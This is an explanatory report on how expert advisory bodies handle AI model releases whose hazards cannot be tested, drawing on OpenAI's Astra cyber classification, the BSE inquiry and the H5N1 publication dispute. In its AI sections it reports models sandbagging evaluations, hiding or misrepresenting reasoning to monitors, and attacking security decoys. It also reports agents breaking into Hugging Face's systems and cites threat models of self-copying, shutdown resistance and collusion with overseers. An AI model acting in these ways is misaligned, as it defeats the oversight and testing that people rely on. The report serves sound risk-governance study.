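# Expert advice on releasing AI models whose hazards cannot yet be tested

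## What the advisers are asked, and why some hazards cannot be tested

Companies and governments ask groups of experts whether a new artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe enough to release. The experts often have to answer without a decisive test, because nobody can find out in advance how people will misuse the model, how it will behave outside the laboratory or how far a harm would spread. Advisers on new infections, food safety and earthquakes have faced the same problem for decades. The question arises mainly for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model may lose that status within a year.

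On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI had a few days of internal test results and some expert opinion. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company regarded the finding as preliminary and had not yet classified the model.

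Advice on what to do with a model in that state could not wait for a release date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during a Critical model's development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI therefore began with its own laboratories, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. It classified the model as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, with limits on its cyber abilities.

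### The decisions open to a developer

Options for releasing an AI model range from fully closed to fully open, as Irene Solaiman described in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Drawing on her work, Seger and colleagues called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), though public argument tends to frame release that way. The useful way for an adviser to order the options is by how much the developer can take back if the advice turns out to be wrong.

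The most reversible option is to keep the model internal, for use only by the developer's own staff and systems, because the company can switch it off, cut its internet access or stop training it. Internal use still carries risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. By November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, according to unnamed sources in Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An adviser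 who recommends internal use needs evidence for it, as for any other use.

The next option is access for vetted users, such as security researchers whose identity the developer has checked. The developer can close a user's account but cannot retrieve what the user has already made with the model, so safety depends mostly on the vetting.

The developer can also sell the public access to the model while keeping it on its own computers and monitoring use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this idea to Shevlane, who named it structured access. People use the model through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke permission. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024), the developer can update or withdraw every instance with little disruption while the model runs only on a hosted service with a small set of customers.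 The developer can still update or withdraw a model that the wider public uses, but far more people will have had time to find a use the developer missed.

The last option is to publish open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour, and anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from a European think tank, compares this to a device without an undo button. Not everyone can run a published model immediately, however. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run it, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) stresses that being able to download a model is therefore different from being able to use it. More people will be able to run the model as computing gets cheaper, and the developer cannot control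 how quickly that happens.

A developer can move through these options in stages, with a new decision before each one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends staging because developers and defenders can watch what happens each time access widens. The time between announcing a model and releasing its weights has varied widely. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Moonshot took eleven days with Kimi K3, and Meta and DeepSeek released the weights of Llama 3.1 and R1 on the day they announced them. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so an eleven-day stage can reveal little beyond crude faults. Developers also don't always control the timetable. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked twelve days after its first hosted release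 in 2022. Advisers who recommend hosted access should therefore also assess how well the developer can guard the weights.

The options also apply to parts of a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give broad access to Astra but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. An adviser asked a yes-or-no question can often answer with a condition of this kind.

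### Advising, deciding and vetoing

An advisory body recommends a course of action, which the decision-maker is free to reject. The decision-maker chooses and accepts the remaining risk. A body with a veto can block the decision-maker's choice but usually cannot replace it with its own.

OpenAI's rules separate these roles. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. The rules also let the company's leaders decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its opinion. Experts can block a release this way where the law or a company's rules require their opinion. An announcement that a safety group "reviewed" a model therefore does not establish that the group agreed.

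Several kinds of body do this work. Company safety groups are made up of insiders, who see the test results first but whose careers depend on the company. Board committees oversee the executives. Zico Kolter, a university computer scientist, chairs the one at OpenAI, and OpenAI arranged for the company's leadership to brief it on safety evaluations before major releases. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, employ public scientists to test models, usually with the developer's cooperation. Statutory expert panels, common in medicines and vaccines, are created by a law that sets their duties. Outside auditors examine a company's evidence or its compliance with its own rules. All of these bodies depend to some degree on the developer for access and information. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a common framework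 within a year that would include shared approaches to testing and independent oversight, Business Standard reported.

### Four reasons why a decisive test may not exist

Any advisory body may find that the test it most wants does not exist. An untestable hazard here means a possible harm that no available, lawful and valid test can confirm or exclude before release. Four obstacles can make a hazard untestable, and they call for different responses.

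Some hazards cannot be tested because the decisive experiment would be a crime or a grave wrong. Researchers do infect volunteers with some mild or treatable diseases, but no ethics committee would let them do so with a new and possibly lethal virus to see whether it spreads. OpenAI's Critical level refers to many hardened real-world systems, and direct proof would mean attacking power grids or hospital networks without their owners' consent. The evaluators instead tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Whether it could do the same to "many critical systems" is a judgement. Secrecy can also prevent a decisive test. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Even a lawful test may cause the kind of harm it was meant to measure,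 as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

In other cases evaluators can measure only a proxy for what they care about. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, OpenAI tests it on information about five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including laboratory troubleshooting. Good answers do not show that a novice using the model would succeed in the laboratory.

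Proxy tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in Astra's training data and built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Understatement is harder to correct. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may later draw out more. Success on a sound test can therefore establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Careful evaluators often conclude only that they "cannot rule out" the ability. Some developers respond with a precautionary classification, treating a model as past a capability threshold (the point at which their rules require stronger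 safeguards) because the evidence cannot show that it is below.

A third obstacle, which has no close parallel in biology, is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. This is usually called sandbagging, which OpenAI defines as a tendency to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from performance in real conditions. OpenAI proposes either finding a method that overcomes the effect or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Such a bound is difficult to set when the model may be concealing the ability in question. Mills's unnamed sources said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for human monitors, but no published data accompanied these reports. OpenAI also ran tests with decoys that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned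 task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is a good sign, but a model that recognised the decoys would produce the same result.

Finally, the harm may depend on what millions of people do after release. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million requests. A trial of 10,000 requests will miss the fault 99 times in 100, but a service that handles 100 million requests will have about a hundred failures on average. Users also modify models. CFG cites research in which people accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by training it further on their own data, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

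Staged release helps most with this last problem, because wider use provides the evidence that earlier tests could not. It helps much less when a test would be unlawful at any stage, or when a model conceals an ability until conditions favor using it.

### Transmissibility, and what corresponds to it in a model

Transmissibility, the readiness with which an infectious agent passes from one host to another, is the classic untestable hazard. Epidemiologists summarise it in the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. In a simple model with no immunity,

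*R* = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious.

An infected person who has ten contacts a day for five infectious days has 50 contacts in all. If the chance of infection per contact is 1%, *R* is 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with one person dies out after two cases on average, including the first. If the chance is 3%, *R* is 1.5, and the twentieth round of infection brings more than 3,300 new cases, as long as nearly everyone is still susceptible. Scientists cannot measure the chance per contact in people before an outbreak. They can infect ferrets or cell cultures, but extrapolating the results to humans may introduce an error larger than the two percentage points that separate these outcomes. The number of contacts depends on how people live and on what officials tell them.

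For an AI model, the corresponding unknown is whether a capability or behaviour will spread beyond the copies its developer controls. The most obvious way is through copied weights. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models when CFG wrote, and a fault in a popular base model can pass to the variants that others build from it. Researchers are developing ways to trace which models derive from others, such as watermarks in the weights, but a watermark does not let the developer recall a copy.

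Methods spread too. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek released six models made this way alongside R1. A published training recipe can also let another laboratory reproduce an ability without copying any weights.

The least understood route involves agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. One agent's output can become another's instructions, so a trick for getting round a restriction might pass between them with no person involved. In 2025 OpenAI's framework placed two related hazards in a category for research rather than formal tracking. The first is a model that can copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and the second is a model that colludes with the systems meant to oversee it. OpenAI described its account of the self-copying threat as still immature.

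The comparison with infection has limits. Models have no accepted equivalent of *R*, people do most of the copying deliberately, and, unlike an infection, the same ability may arise independently in another laboratory. But advisers face the same problem in both cases, because the total harm depends on a rate of spread that is unknown at the time of the decision, and a small error in estimating that rate can change the answer completely.

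### Two ways to be wrong

A reassurance is premature if it claims more safety than the evidence supports at the time, even if no harm follows. If harm does follow, people have dropped precautions they might have kept, officials have lost time, and the public has less reason to believe the same advisers later, even when they are right. People usually make this error by treating a lack of observed harm as proof of safety. CFG warns against doing so with open-weight models, which had not caused widespread catastrophe by 2025. The warning is sound for future models, although a clean record is modest evidence about the models that have it.

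A developer can also make the opposite error and withhold or limit a model whose release would have done little harm. This hurts people who would have used it well. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including work with no apparent link to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from repairing their own weaknesses at a time when attackers were using AI too. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

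The value of a restriction also depends on what others have released. If attackers can download an adequate substitute, withholding a model mainly delays honest users. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that OpenAI rigorously confirms this has happened, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Advisers then have to judge how much danger the model would add to what is already available, and the answer can change within weeks.

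A developer can lift a restriction next month, having lost a month's benefit, but nobody can withdraw published weights. This is a reason to be more cautious about open weights than about a small trial with vetted users. Restriction can also cause harm, since attackers may be the first to find a flaw that defenders would have found in that month. Past decisions are hard to learn from because, although a harmful release leaves victims and leads to an inquiry, a restriction that prevented a disaster looks the same afterwards as one that prevented nothing. Advisers can usually tell the two restrictions apart only if the developer later releases the model, or a competitor releases an equivalent one, and someone records what happens.

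## The BSE inquiry: how an expert group came to reassure

Britain has an unusually full record of one such judgement and its consequences. The judgement concerned bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. In February 1989 four scientists advised the government that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, and ministers repeated the advice for seven years. On 20 March 1996 ministers announced that people had probably caught the disease. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, according to the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit.

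The record comes mainly from a public inquiry led by a senior judge, Lord Phillips, which the Labour government announced in December 1997. The BSE Inquiry (2000) had three members and examined what the authorities did up to the day of the 1996 announcement. Its hearings began in March 1998, and it expected to finish by June 1999 but reported in October 2000, in sixteen volumes, with the evidence online. Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, chaired the scientists. The Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), in its catalogue of his papers, calls their report pivotal to the Inquiry. The Inquiry devoted one volume to the scientists' report and referred to it in all the others.

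The many letters, minutes and statements let a reader follow how a guarded opinion turned into a public assurance. One case cannot show how often expert bodies go wrong in this way, because governments hold inquiries into advice that failed and rarely examine in such detail a committee whose reassurance turned out to be right. Many of the witnesses were also recalling meetings from ten years before, and they knew by then how events had turned out.

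### Why nobody could test the risk to people

The Central Veterinary Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), first identified BSE in November 1986, in the brain of a dead cow. The brain looked spongy, as brains do in scrapie, a disease of sheep, and in Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal disease of people. *The Politics of BSE* (Packer, 2006) reports that a MAFF epidemiologist concluded in December 1987 that meat and bonemeal had helped to spread BSE. Meat and bonemeal is a protein feed made from rendered carcasses, so cattle had been eating the remains of other cattle and sheep. The public health question was whether people could catch BSE by eating the cattle.

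Feeding infected tissue to volunteers was out of the question. Doctors could watch for cases in the population instead, but these diseases take years to cause symptoms. At a meeting at the Royal Society in 2001, summarised in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The BSE Inquiry* (2001), one speaker cited a study of a local cluster of cases that suggested an incubation period of 12 to 15 years. On that estimate, a person infected in 1984, the year of the first recognised case in cattle, would have fallen ill between 1996 and 1999.

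The absence of human cases in 1989 was therefore very weak evidence that BSE could not infect people. Even if it could, doctors would very probably have seen no cases by then.

Vets had no test for BSE in living cattle. They could recognise cattle that staggered or behaved strangely, but infected cattle that still looked healthy went to the slaughterhouse with the rest. These animals far outnumbered the sick ones. Times Higher Education's *Too secret...too late* (1998) reported more than a million infected cattle, when confirmed cases numbered between 170,000 and 200,000. On those figures, at least four in five infected animals never became a confirmed case.

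Researchers could try to infect other species, but each experiment took years and could give only indirect evidence of the risk to people. The government announced the infection of a pig in September 1990 and of marmosets, which are small monkeys, in March 1992. In both experiments researchers had injected the infected material, so the results did not show what would happen to a person who ate it.

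Scientists relied on an analogy with scrapie. People had eaten sheep with the disease for more than two centuries, and nobody had found that it made them ill. If BSE was scrapie that had moved into cattle, it would probably be harmless to people too. The argument was reasonable in 1988, but nobody had checked its assumptions that BSE came from scrapie and that the agent had not become able to infect people as it passed through cattle.

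### Four scientists and the ministry's figures

The government set up the working party on 21 April 1988. Sir Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer, who feared "potentially a very serious problem", asked Southwood to serve. Southwood's three colleagues were John Walton, a neurologist, Anthony Epstein, a virologist, and William Martin, a veterinary scientist. Nicholson noted in *BSE Inquiry out in the open* that none of the four had active research experience of spongiform diseases.

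One advantage of choosing outsiders was that they had no theory of the disease to defend. But they had to take most of their facts from MAFF, whose laboratory held the case records, much as outside advisers on an AI model depend on the developer's data. MAFF and the Department of Health also each supplied a secretary to the group. MAFF was responsible for both food safety and the prosperity of farming, and Southwood told the Inquiry that its scientists and civil servants had a "marked tendency to be optimistic".

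He also said that Sir Derek Andrews, the ministry's most senior official, had told him at the outset that he hoped the recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998), wrote to the Inquiry that there was no record of anything that could be interpreted that way. Whichever account is correct, the working party's first important recommendation cost money, contrary to the hope attributed to Andrews.

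The members made that recommendation in the summer of 1988, advising the government to slaughter sick cattle and destroy the whole carcass. John Wilesmith, head of epidemiology at the Central Veterinary Laboratory, had told them that when a cow showed signs of the disease, "the head is taken off with ..." and the rest went into the food chain. Southwood said they were horrified. A slaughter scheme with compensation for farmers began on 8 August.

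The government had meanwhile banned the feeding of ruminant protein to cattle and sheep from 18 July. The ban was to last only six months, and Southwood recalled in *Too secret...too late* that the committee had to press ministers to make it indefinite. Farmers held large stocks of the feed, as a participant at the Royal Society meeting remarked, but the committee did not realise how large they were.

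The working party also had to predict how big the cattle epidemic would become. Southwood calculated a figure himself, but Wilesmith, who attended many of the meetings, criticised it as "much too high". He thought the epidemic had peaked and would soon decline. "Mr Wilesmith was the epidemiologist and we therefore took (his) lower estimate," Southwood told the Inquiry. Wilesmith's estimate was 17,000 to 20,000 cases in all. Farmers and vets had reported the 100,000th case by July 1993, and by 1998 the total was about ten times the forecast.

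The forecast went wrong largely because it assumed the feed ban would work. If no calf ate infected feed after July 1988, later cases could come only from cattle that already had the disease, and the numbers would fall as those animals died. But farmers and feed suppliers widely ignored the ban. In March 1991 the government announced the first case in an animal born after the ban took effect. Feed left over from before the ban might have explained one such case, but more followed. Ministers still defended the ban's effectiveness until 1996, on the laboratory's advice.

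Roy Anderson, a leading epidemiologist of infectious disease at Oxford, could have provided a second opinion, but he told the BSE Inquiry that the laboratory had several times refused his team access to its database between 1989 and 1991. He got the data in 1996, after a minister intervened, and showed within weeks that the disease was not under control. He estimated that the delay had led to 250,000 extra infections in cattle. That figure assumes that ministers would have acted on his results, and Anderson, who called the laboratory's work "amateur", was not a neutral witness. But Wilesmith said in a statement reproduced by the Inquiry that he had been in frequent contact with other scientists up to February 1989, and he listed visits such as one from a Canadian government epidemiologist. Both accounts can be true, since Wilesmith could have discussed BSE freely with colleagues and still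 kept the database to himself. However, no outsider could check the forecast without the database.

### How the warning fell away

The working party reported in February 1989 that the risk to people appeared remote. It judged that cattle would probably prove a "dead-end host", meaning they would not pass the disease on, and that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. In the next sentence it warned that "if our assessments of these likelihoods are incorrect, the implications would be extremely serious."

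A minister could read the first of these sentences as meaning that he had little to worry about, and the second as advice to take precautions in case the first was wrong. The report included no guidance on how to weigh them against each other, or on how much evidence supported "most unlikely".

Ministers mostly used the first sentence. On 16 February, just after the government received the report, the junior agriculture minister Donald Thompson told the Commons that there was "no evidence" that the disease could be transmitted to humans, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. The claim was accurate, but no such evidence could yet have existed. The government published the report on 27 February. In the government's response, which Hansard carries under 10 March, the agriculture minister John MacGregor described the risk of transmission to humans as "very remote", although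 the working party had written only "remote". The government used MacGregor's wording in the House of Lords too.

An exchange on 4 April better shows how the finding came to be used. Ron Davies, a Labour MP, asked whether the ministry had assessed the hazard from eating cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. The question mattered because these animals were still entering the food chain. Thompson's full reply in Hansard was a single sentence saying that the Southwood report concluded that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. He left out the warning and used a general opinion to answer a specific question that the working party had not properly dealt with. In 2000 the Inquiry criticised the working party for not drawing attention to the possible risk from incubating cattle, as Farmers Weekly's *BSE* (2000) reported.

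The scientists had softened parts of their report themselves before politicians made its message less balanced. Drug companies used serum from cattle in a range of vaccines and other medicines, and injection is a more direct route into the body than eating. The report said that this risk too "appeared remote". Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999) reports that Southwood later admitted the working party had played it down because its members feared that a stronger warning would lead people to refuse vaccination and so cause unnecessary deaths. In July 1989 he wrote privately to David Tyrrell, his successor as the government's leading adviser on BSE, that he had the danger of injections "very much in mind". The letter became public years later, in a story that Farmers Weekly covered in *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989*.

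The fear about vaccination was serious, since measles and whooping cough were known to kill and BSE in people was a conjecture. But because the members wrote "remote" when they meant "worrying, but less so than an outbreak of measles", readers could not separate the scientific estimate from the decision about what the public could bear to hear. A reader who took "remote" at face value in the passage on vaccines had no reason to read it differently in the passage on food. Phillips concluded from such episodes, in words quoted by The Independent, that an advisory committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" for fear of alarming the public.

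The report's recommendations had a similar gap. It advised makers of baby food to leave out certain cattle offal, but proposed no limit for anyone else. Perhaps the members thought that infants were more vulnerable, or that the measure was so cheap that even a remote risk justified it. The public could not tell the reason, and a parent might reasonably have asked why a five-year-old could eat offal that a baby should not.

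### The offal ban, the cat and the reversal

Within four months the government went further than its advisers. On 13 June 1989 it announced that it would ban specified bovine offal (brain, spinal cord and other organs likely to carry the infection) from human food. The ban took effect on 13 November. It applied to healthy cattle as well as sick ones, so it reduced the danger Davies had asked about, from animals still incubating the disease.

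According to Hansard, MacGregor told the Commons that the working party regarded the risk to humans as remote and that the government was acting "as a matter of extreme prudence". The ban was the most valuable protection the public received before 1996, and the Inquiry later criticised the government for presenting it in a way that played down its importance for human health.

The presentation probably affected how carefully people followed the rules. Slaughterhouse workers had to remove spinal cords thoroughly, hundreds of times a day, and had less reason to take trouble over a rule that the minister called more than the science required. Local authorities enforced the rules until April 1995, when a national Meat Hygiene Service took over and slaughterhouses had to start staining the offal with a dye so that nobody could mistake it for food. Processors were allowed to keep stripping the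 last scraps of meat from cattle backbones by machine until 15 December 1995, six years after the ban, although these scraps could include spinal cord. The Inquiry found significant failures of enforcement. Hansard (2001) reports a Commons debate in which the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, cited the Inquiry's view that a political preference for deregulation had made these failures worse.

In April 1990 the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), chaired by Tyrrell, took over the scientific advice. It grew out of a research committee that Southwood had recommended. On 10 May, five weeks after SEAC's creation, scientists found a spongiform encephalopathy in a domestic cat. Cats had lived around sheep for as long as people had, and were not known to catch scrapie. If the cat had caught BSE from its food, then BSE could infect a species that scrapie apparently could not, and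 the comparison with scrapie no longer gave much reassurance about the risk to humans. One cat did not prove that people were at risk, but such a finding should have reopened the question in public.

Instead the reassurance grew more emphatic. On 16 May John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor, fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press. Acheson, who had been very worried in 1988, said everyone could safely eat beef, including children and hospital patients. The infections in the pig and marmosets came later, and the number of cattle cases passed 100,000. Scientists and officials revised their view of the risk as the results came in and tightened the rules several times, but they never clearly told the public that they had changed their minds.

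The advice finally changed because of disease monitoring in people. The working party had recommended that doctors monitor CJD, and a surveillance unit in Edinburgh had been doing so since 1990. By March 1996 it had found ten cases of an apparently new form of the disease in unusually young patients. SEAC concluded that the probable cause was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989, and the government announced this on 20 March. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. On 3 April the government announced a scheme to keep cattle over thirty months old out of the food supply.

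SEAC's conclusion immediately made the offal ban, which ministers had described as extreme prudence, their main argument that beef was now safe. After years of unqualified assurances from the government, few people believed even the sound parts of its case.

After the reversal, official advice became more cautious. The government banned the sale of beef on the bone in December 1997 and lifted the ban two years later. At the Royal Society meeting in 2001, one speaker called official statements about future cases too cautious and expected only a few hundred more deaths, while others replied that susceptibility varied between people in ways nobody understood. The speaker's forecast was roughly right, but the death toll does not excuse the reassurance of 1989, because the working party could not have known that deaths would number in the hundreds rather than the tens of thousands.

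### The dispute over the cause

The Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. According to the summary in the Health Foundation's *BSE outbreak* (2000), ministers and officials meant well, but their wish to avoid alarm contributed to the failures, and the campaign of reassurance was a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed. Phillips thought that many people in government could see the risk objectively but, in the report's words, "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen."

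This explains a good deal, including why officials introduced a sensible ban and then neglected to enforce it. But sincere people can give premature reassurance as easily as liars can, so clearing people of lying doesn't settle whether they reassured the public too soon. Brown told the Commons in 2001 that ministers had known since 24 February 1988 that civil servants were concerned about a link with human health, and that they had not told the public. He was a Labour minister speaking of a Conservative government, although he took his facts from the Inquiry.

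The policy researchers Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone went further and argued that officials had shaped the advice itself to protect the beef trade. The best evidence for this in the testimony is the handling of the forecast. The ministry's epidemiologist persuaded the working party to lower its figure, and his laboratory then withheld the data from a critic. An episode from 1992 also supports their argument. Gummer had accepted a recommendation from the animal scientist Eric Lamming for a permanent committee on animal feed, but ministers dropped it after a reshuffle. The Inquiry obtained a letter in which a junior minister, Nicholas Soames, worried that such a committee was "almost bound to recommend tightening regulations". A department can influence the advice it receives by not appointing advisers whose recommendations it expects to dislike.

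Other facts fit this account badly. The working party's first proposals cost public money and hurt the feed industry. Its members softened the passage on vaccines to protect vaccination, which had nothing to do with beef. And the government imposed the offal ban, at some cost to the trade, though the working party had not asked for it. The record supports the narrower charge that MAFF controlled the figures the advice depended on and resisted outside checks on them. It is harder to establish whether its officials did so for the sake of the trade or out of professional pride. Anderson thought the obstruction over data came from the laboratory, not Whitehall.

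Southwood's own view lay somewhere between these accounts. He wrote in 1998 that MAFF had been too optimistic and too "soft" with industry, and that departmental aims could distort independent advice. He also described the officials' dilemma more fairly than most of their critics did. He asked how culpable they would have been if they had sounded the alarm in the 1980s, destroyed the market for beef, and then learned that BSE was only an exotic form of scrapie, harmless to people. That is a good question about how much the government should have restricted, but it has little bearing on what the government should have said. Ministers could have kept beef on sale and told the public that the scientists were unsure.

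Another explanation is that the report itself was at fault, before any minister quoted it. The working party gave likelihoods without explaining the basis for them, and readers have to guess its attitude to uncertainty from recommendations such as the one on baby food. A vague risk assessment can support almost any policy, and officials chose the reading that suited them without misquoting anything. Southwood partly conceded this when he wrote that scientific caveats had permitted "a flexible administrative response and over-simplified reporting". The working party's status made matters worse. A participant at the Royal Society meeting observed that it had begun as an informal group and then found itself making policy. Its four part-time advisers may not have expected Parliament to treat one of their sentences as the official answer for years. The reforms of British scientific advice that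 followed BSE dealt partly with this problem.

Unlike the argument about motives, the explanation based on the report's wording can be checked by reading the report. It accounts less well for the years after 1990. By then SEAC was giving the advice and the evidence from the cat and the marmosets had weakened the original reasoning, so a badly drafted report from 1989 cannot explain why ministers still sounded so certain.

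*The Politics of BSE* sets out the officials' defence at length. Its author, Richard Packer, was MAFF's most senior official from 1993 to 2000, so he has an interest in the verdict, although the Inquiry did not criticise him harshly. He accepts that officials made mistakes but denies any major or intentional wrongdoing. His main argument is that scientists before March 1996 agreed, "with scarcely a qualified dissentient", that BSE was unlikely to affect human health, and that policy has to be judged by what people believed at the time. He also rejects the popular belief in a cover-up, writing that the Inquiry's public hearings showed secrecy was not an issue apart from one incident in 1987. By his account, the belief was so common that in 1999 the Home Office drafted a speech on freedom of information with BSE as its chief example of government secrecy, and removed the passage only after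 MAFF objected.

A similar defence circulated inside government, where Kerr (1998), in *Letter from Gaynor Kerr to Dr R G Will*, stated that successive governments had accepted and acted on all of SEAC's advice. This counts in the ministers' favour, but a committee can get all its advice accepted by learning to recommend only what a ministry will accept. The government was also sometimes slow to respond. Tyrrell told the Inquiry that it had held back his report on research for seven months until it found the money, and he compared this to a plot from *Yes Minister*, a television comedy about scheming civil servants.

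Packer is right about the balance of expert opinion, but that is not enough to support his argument. The doubters included Tim Holt, a newly qualified doctor who warned of a threat to humans in the *British Medical Journal* in 1988, and the microbiologist Richard Lacey. Packer might reply that they were not specialists in these diseases, but neither was anyone on the working party. More importantly, "unlikely" did not mean "safe", and the experts who agreed on "unlikely" had also warned about what would follow if they were wrong. Whether there was secrecy depends largely on what the word means. The Inquiry found no plot to conceal a known danger, but it heard that a government laboratory had withheld data from a qualified outsider for years, and that the working party had kept its real concern about vaccines out of its published report.

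In 1998, Southwood said he had just read the confidential notes of his meetings with ministers in the 1980s, and was glad to see how far he had warned them about "the real risks". If he described the notes accurately, ministers had heard a stronger warning in private than the report gave the public, and had heard it before they began to quote "most unlikely" to Parliament.

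## Three other advisory decisions: the H5N1 papers, the swine flu vaccine and L'Aquila

The scientists who advised on BSE gave a qualified reassurance, and ministers repeated it without the qualifications. Advice about dangers that nobody can test has caused trouble in other ways. In 2011 an American board advised two journals to keep parts of two bird flu papers secret, then reversed itself four months later at a meeting that one of its members called one-sided. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. In L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, an official told residents what the experts thought before the experts had met.

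### Withholding two papers on bird flu

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but it is far deadlier than ordinary flu. A senator at the hearing published as *Biological Security* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012) quoted World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 576 human cases and 339 deaths since 2003. That is a death rate of 59% among known cases, although doctors may have missed mild ones. Nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread easily between people.

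In 2011 two teams found that H5N1 could at least adapt to spread between other mammals. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a modified virus that passed through the air from one ferret to another. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people because ferrets catch human strains and sneeze when ill. The results were uncertain even for ferrets. Paul Keim, acting chair of the board that reviewed the papers, told the senators that the teams had used too few animals for some findings to be definitive.

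Keim's board was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of scientists, doctors, lawyers and security specialists that advises the US government on research that could be misused. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, runs the board and had funded both experiments. A panel that NIH convened in 2006 had asked for work of this kind. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, that panel considered laboratory safety closely, but the possibility of misuse "didn't really surface". The NSABB had recommended in 2007 that researchers report such risks at the start of a project, but scientists resisted new rules and the recommendation had little effect. Members therefore first saw the research in October 2011, after the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

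They spent five and a half weeks on the papers, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. They agreed unanimously that the papers should not appear in full. By a split vote, they then recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data needed to repeat the work. The board had never before advised withholding any research. It reasoned that governments needed to know H5N1 could adapt to mammals, and that the journals could warn them without publishing those details. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota and a member of the board, stressed that nobody could take the details back once they were out.

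The government accepted the advice in December. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the recommendations as non-binding and announced work on a secure way to give the withheld details to people with a legitimate need for them. The journals' editors would consider cutting details from the papers only if such a system existed, and nobody had yet designed one.

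### The second vote

By March 2012 the board had revised versions of both papers to review. Fouchier and Kawaoka had presented their work in February at a closed WHO meeting in Geneva, where most participants were flu researchers and favoured full publication. The two teams then rewrote their papers to explain the benefits and the safety measures. Fouchier also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to a widespread belief.

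People had overstated the result, but it is doubtful how much this correction should have reassured anyone. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, pointed out at the Senate hearing that the modified virus and natural H5N1 killed ferrets under the same conditions. Natural H5N1 is often fatal in people, so the ferret results gave no reason to think that the modified virus would be milder in humans.

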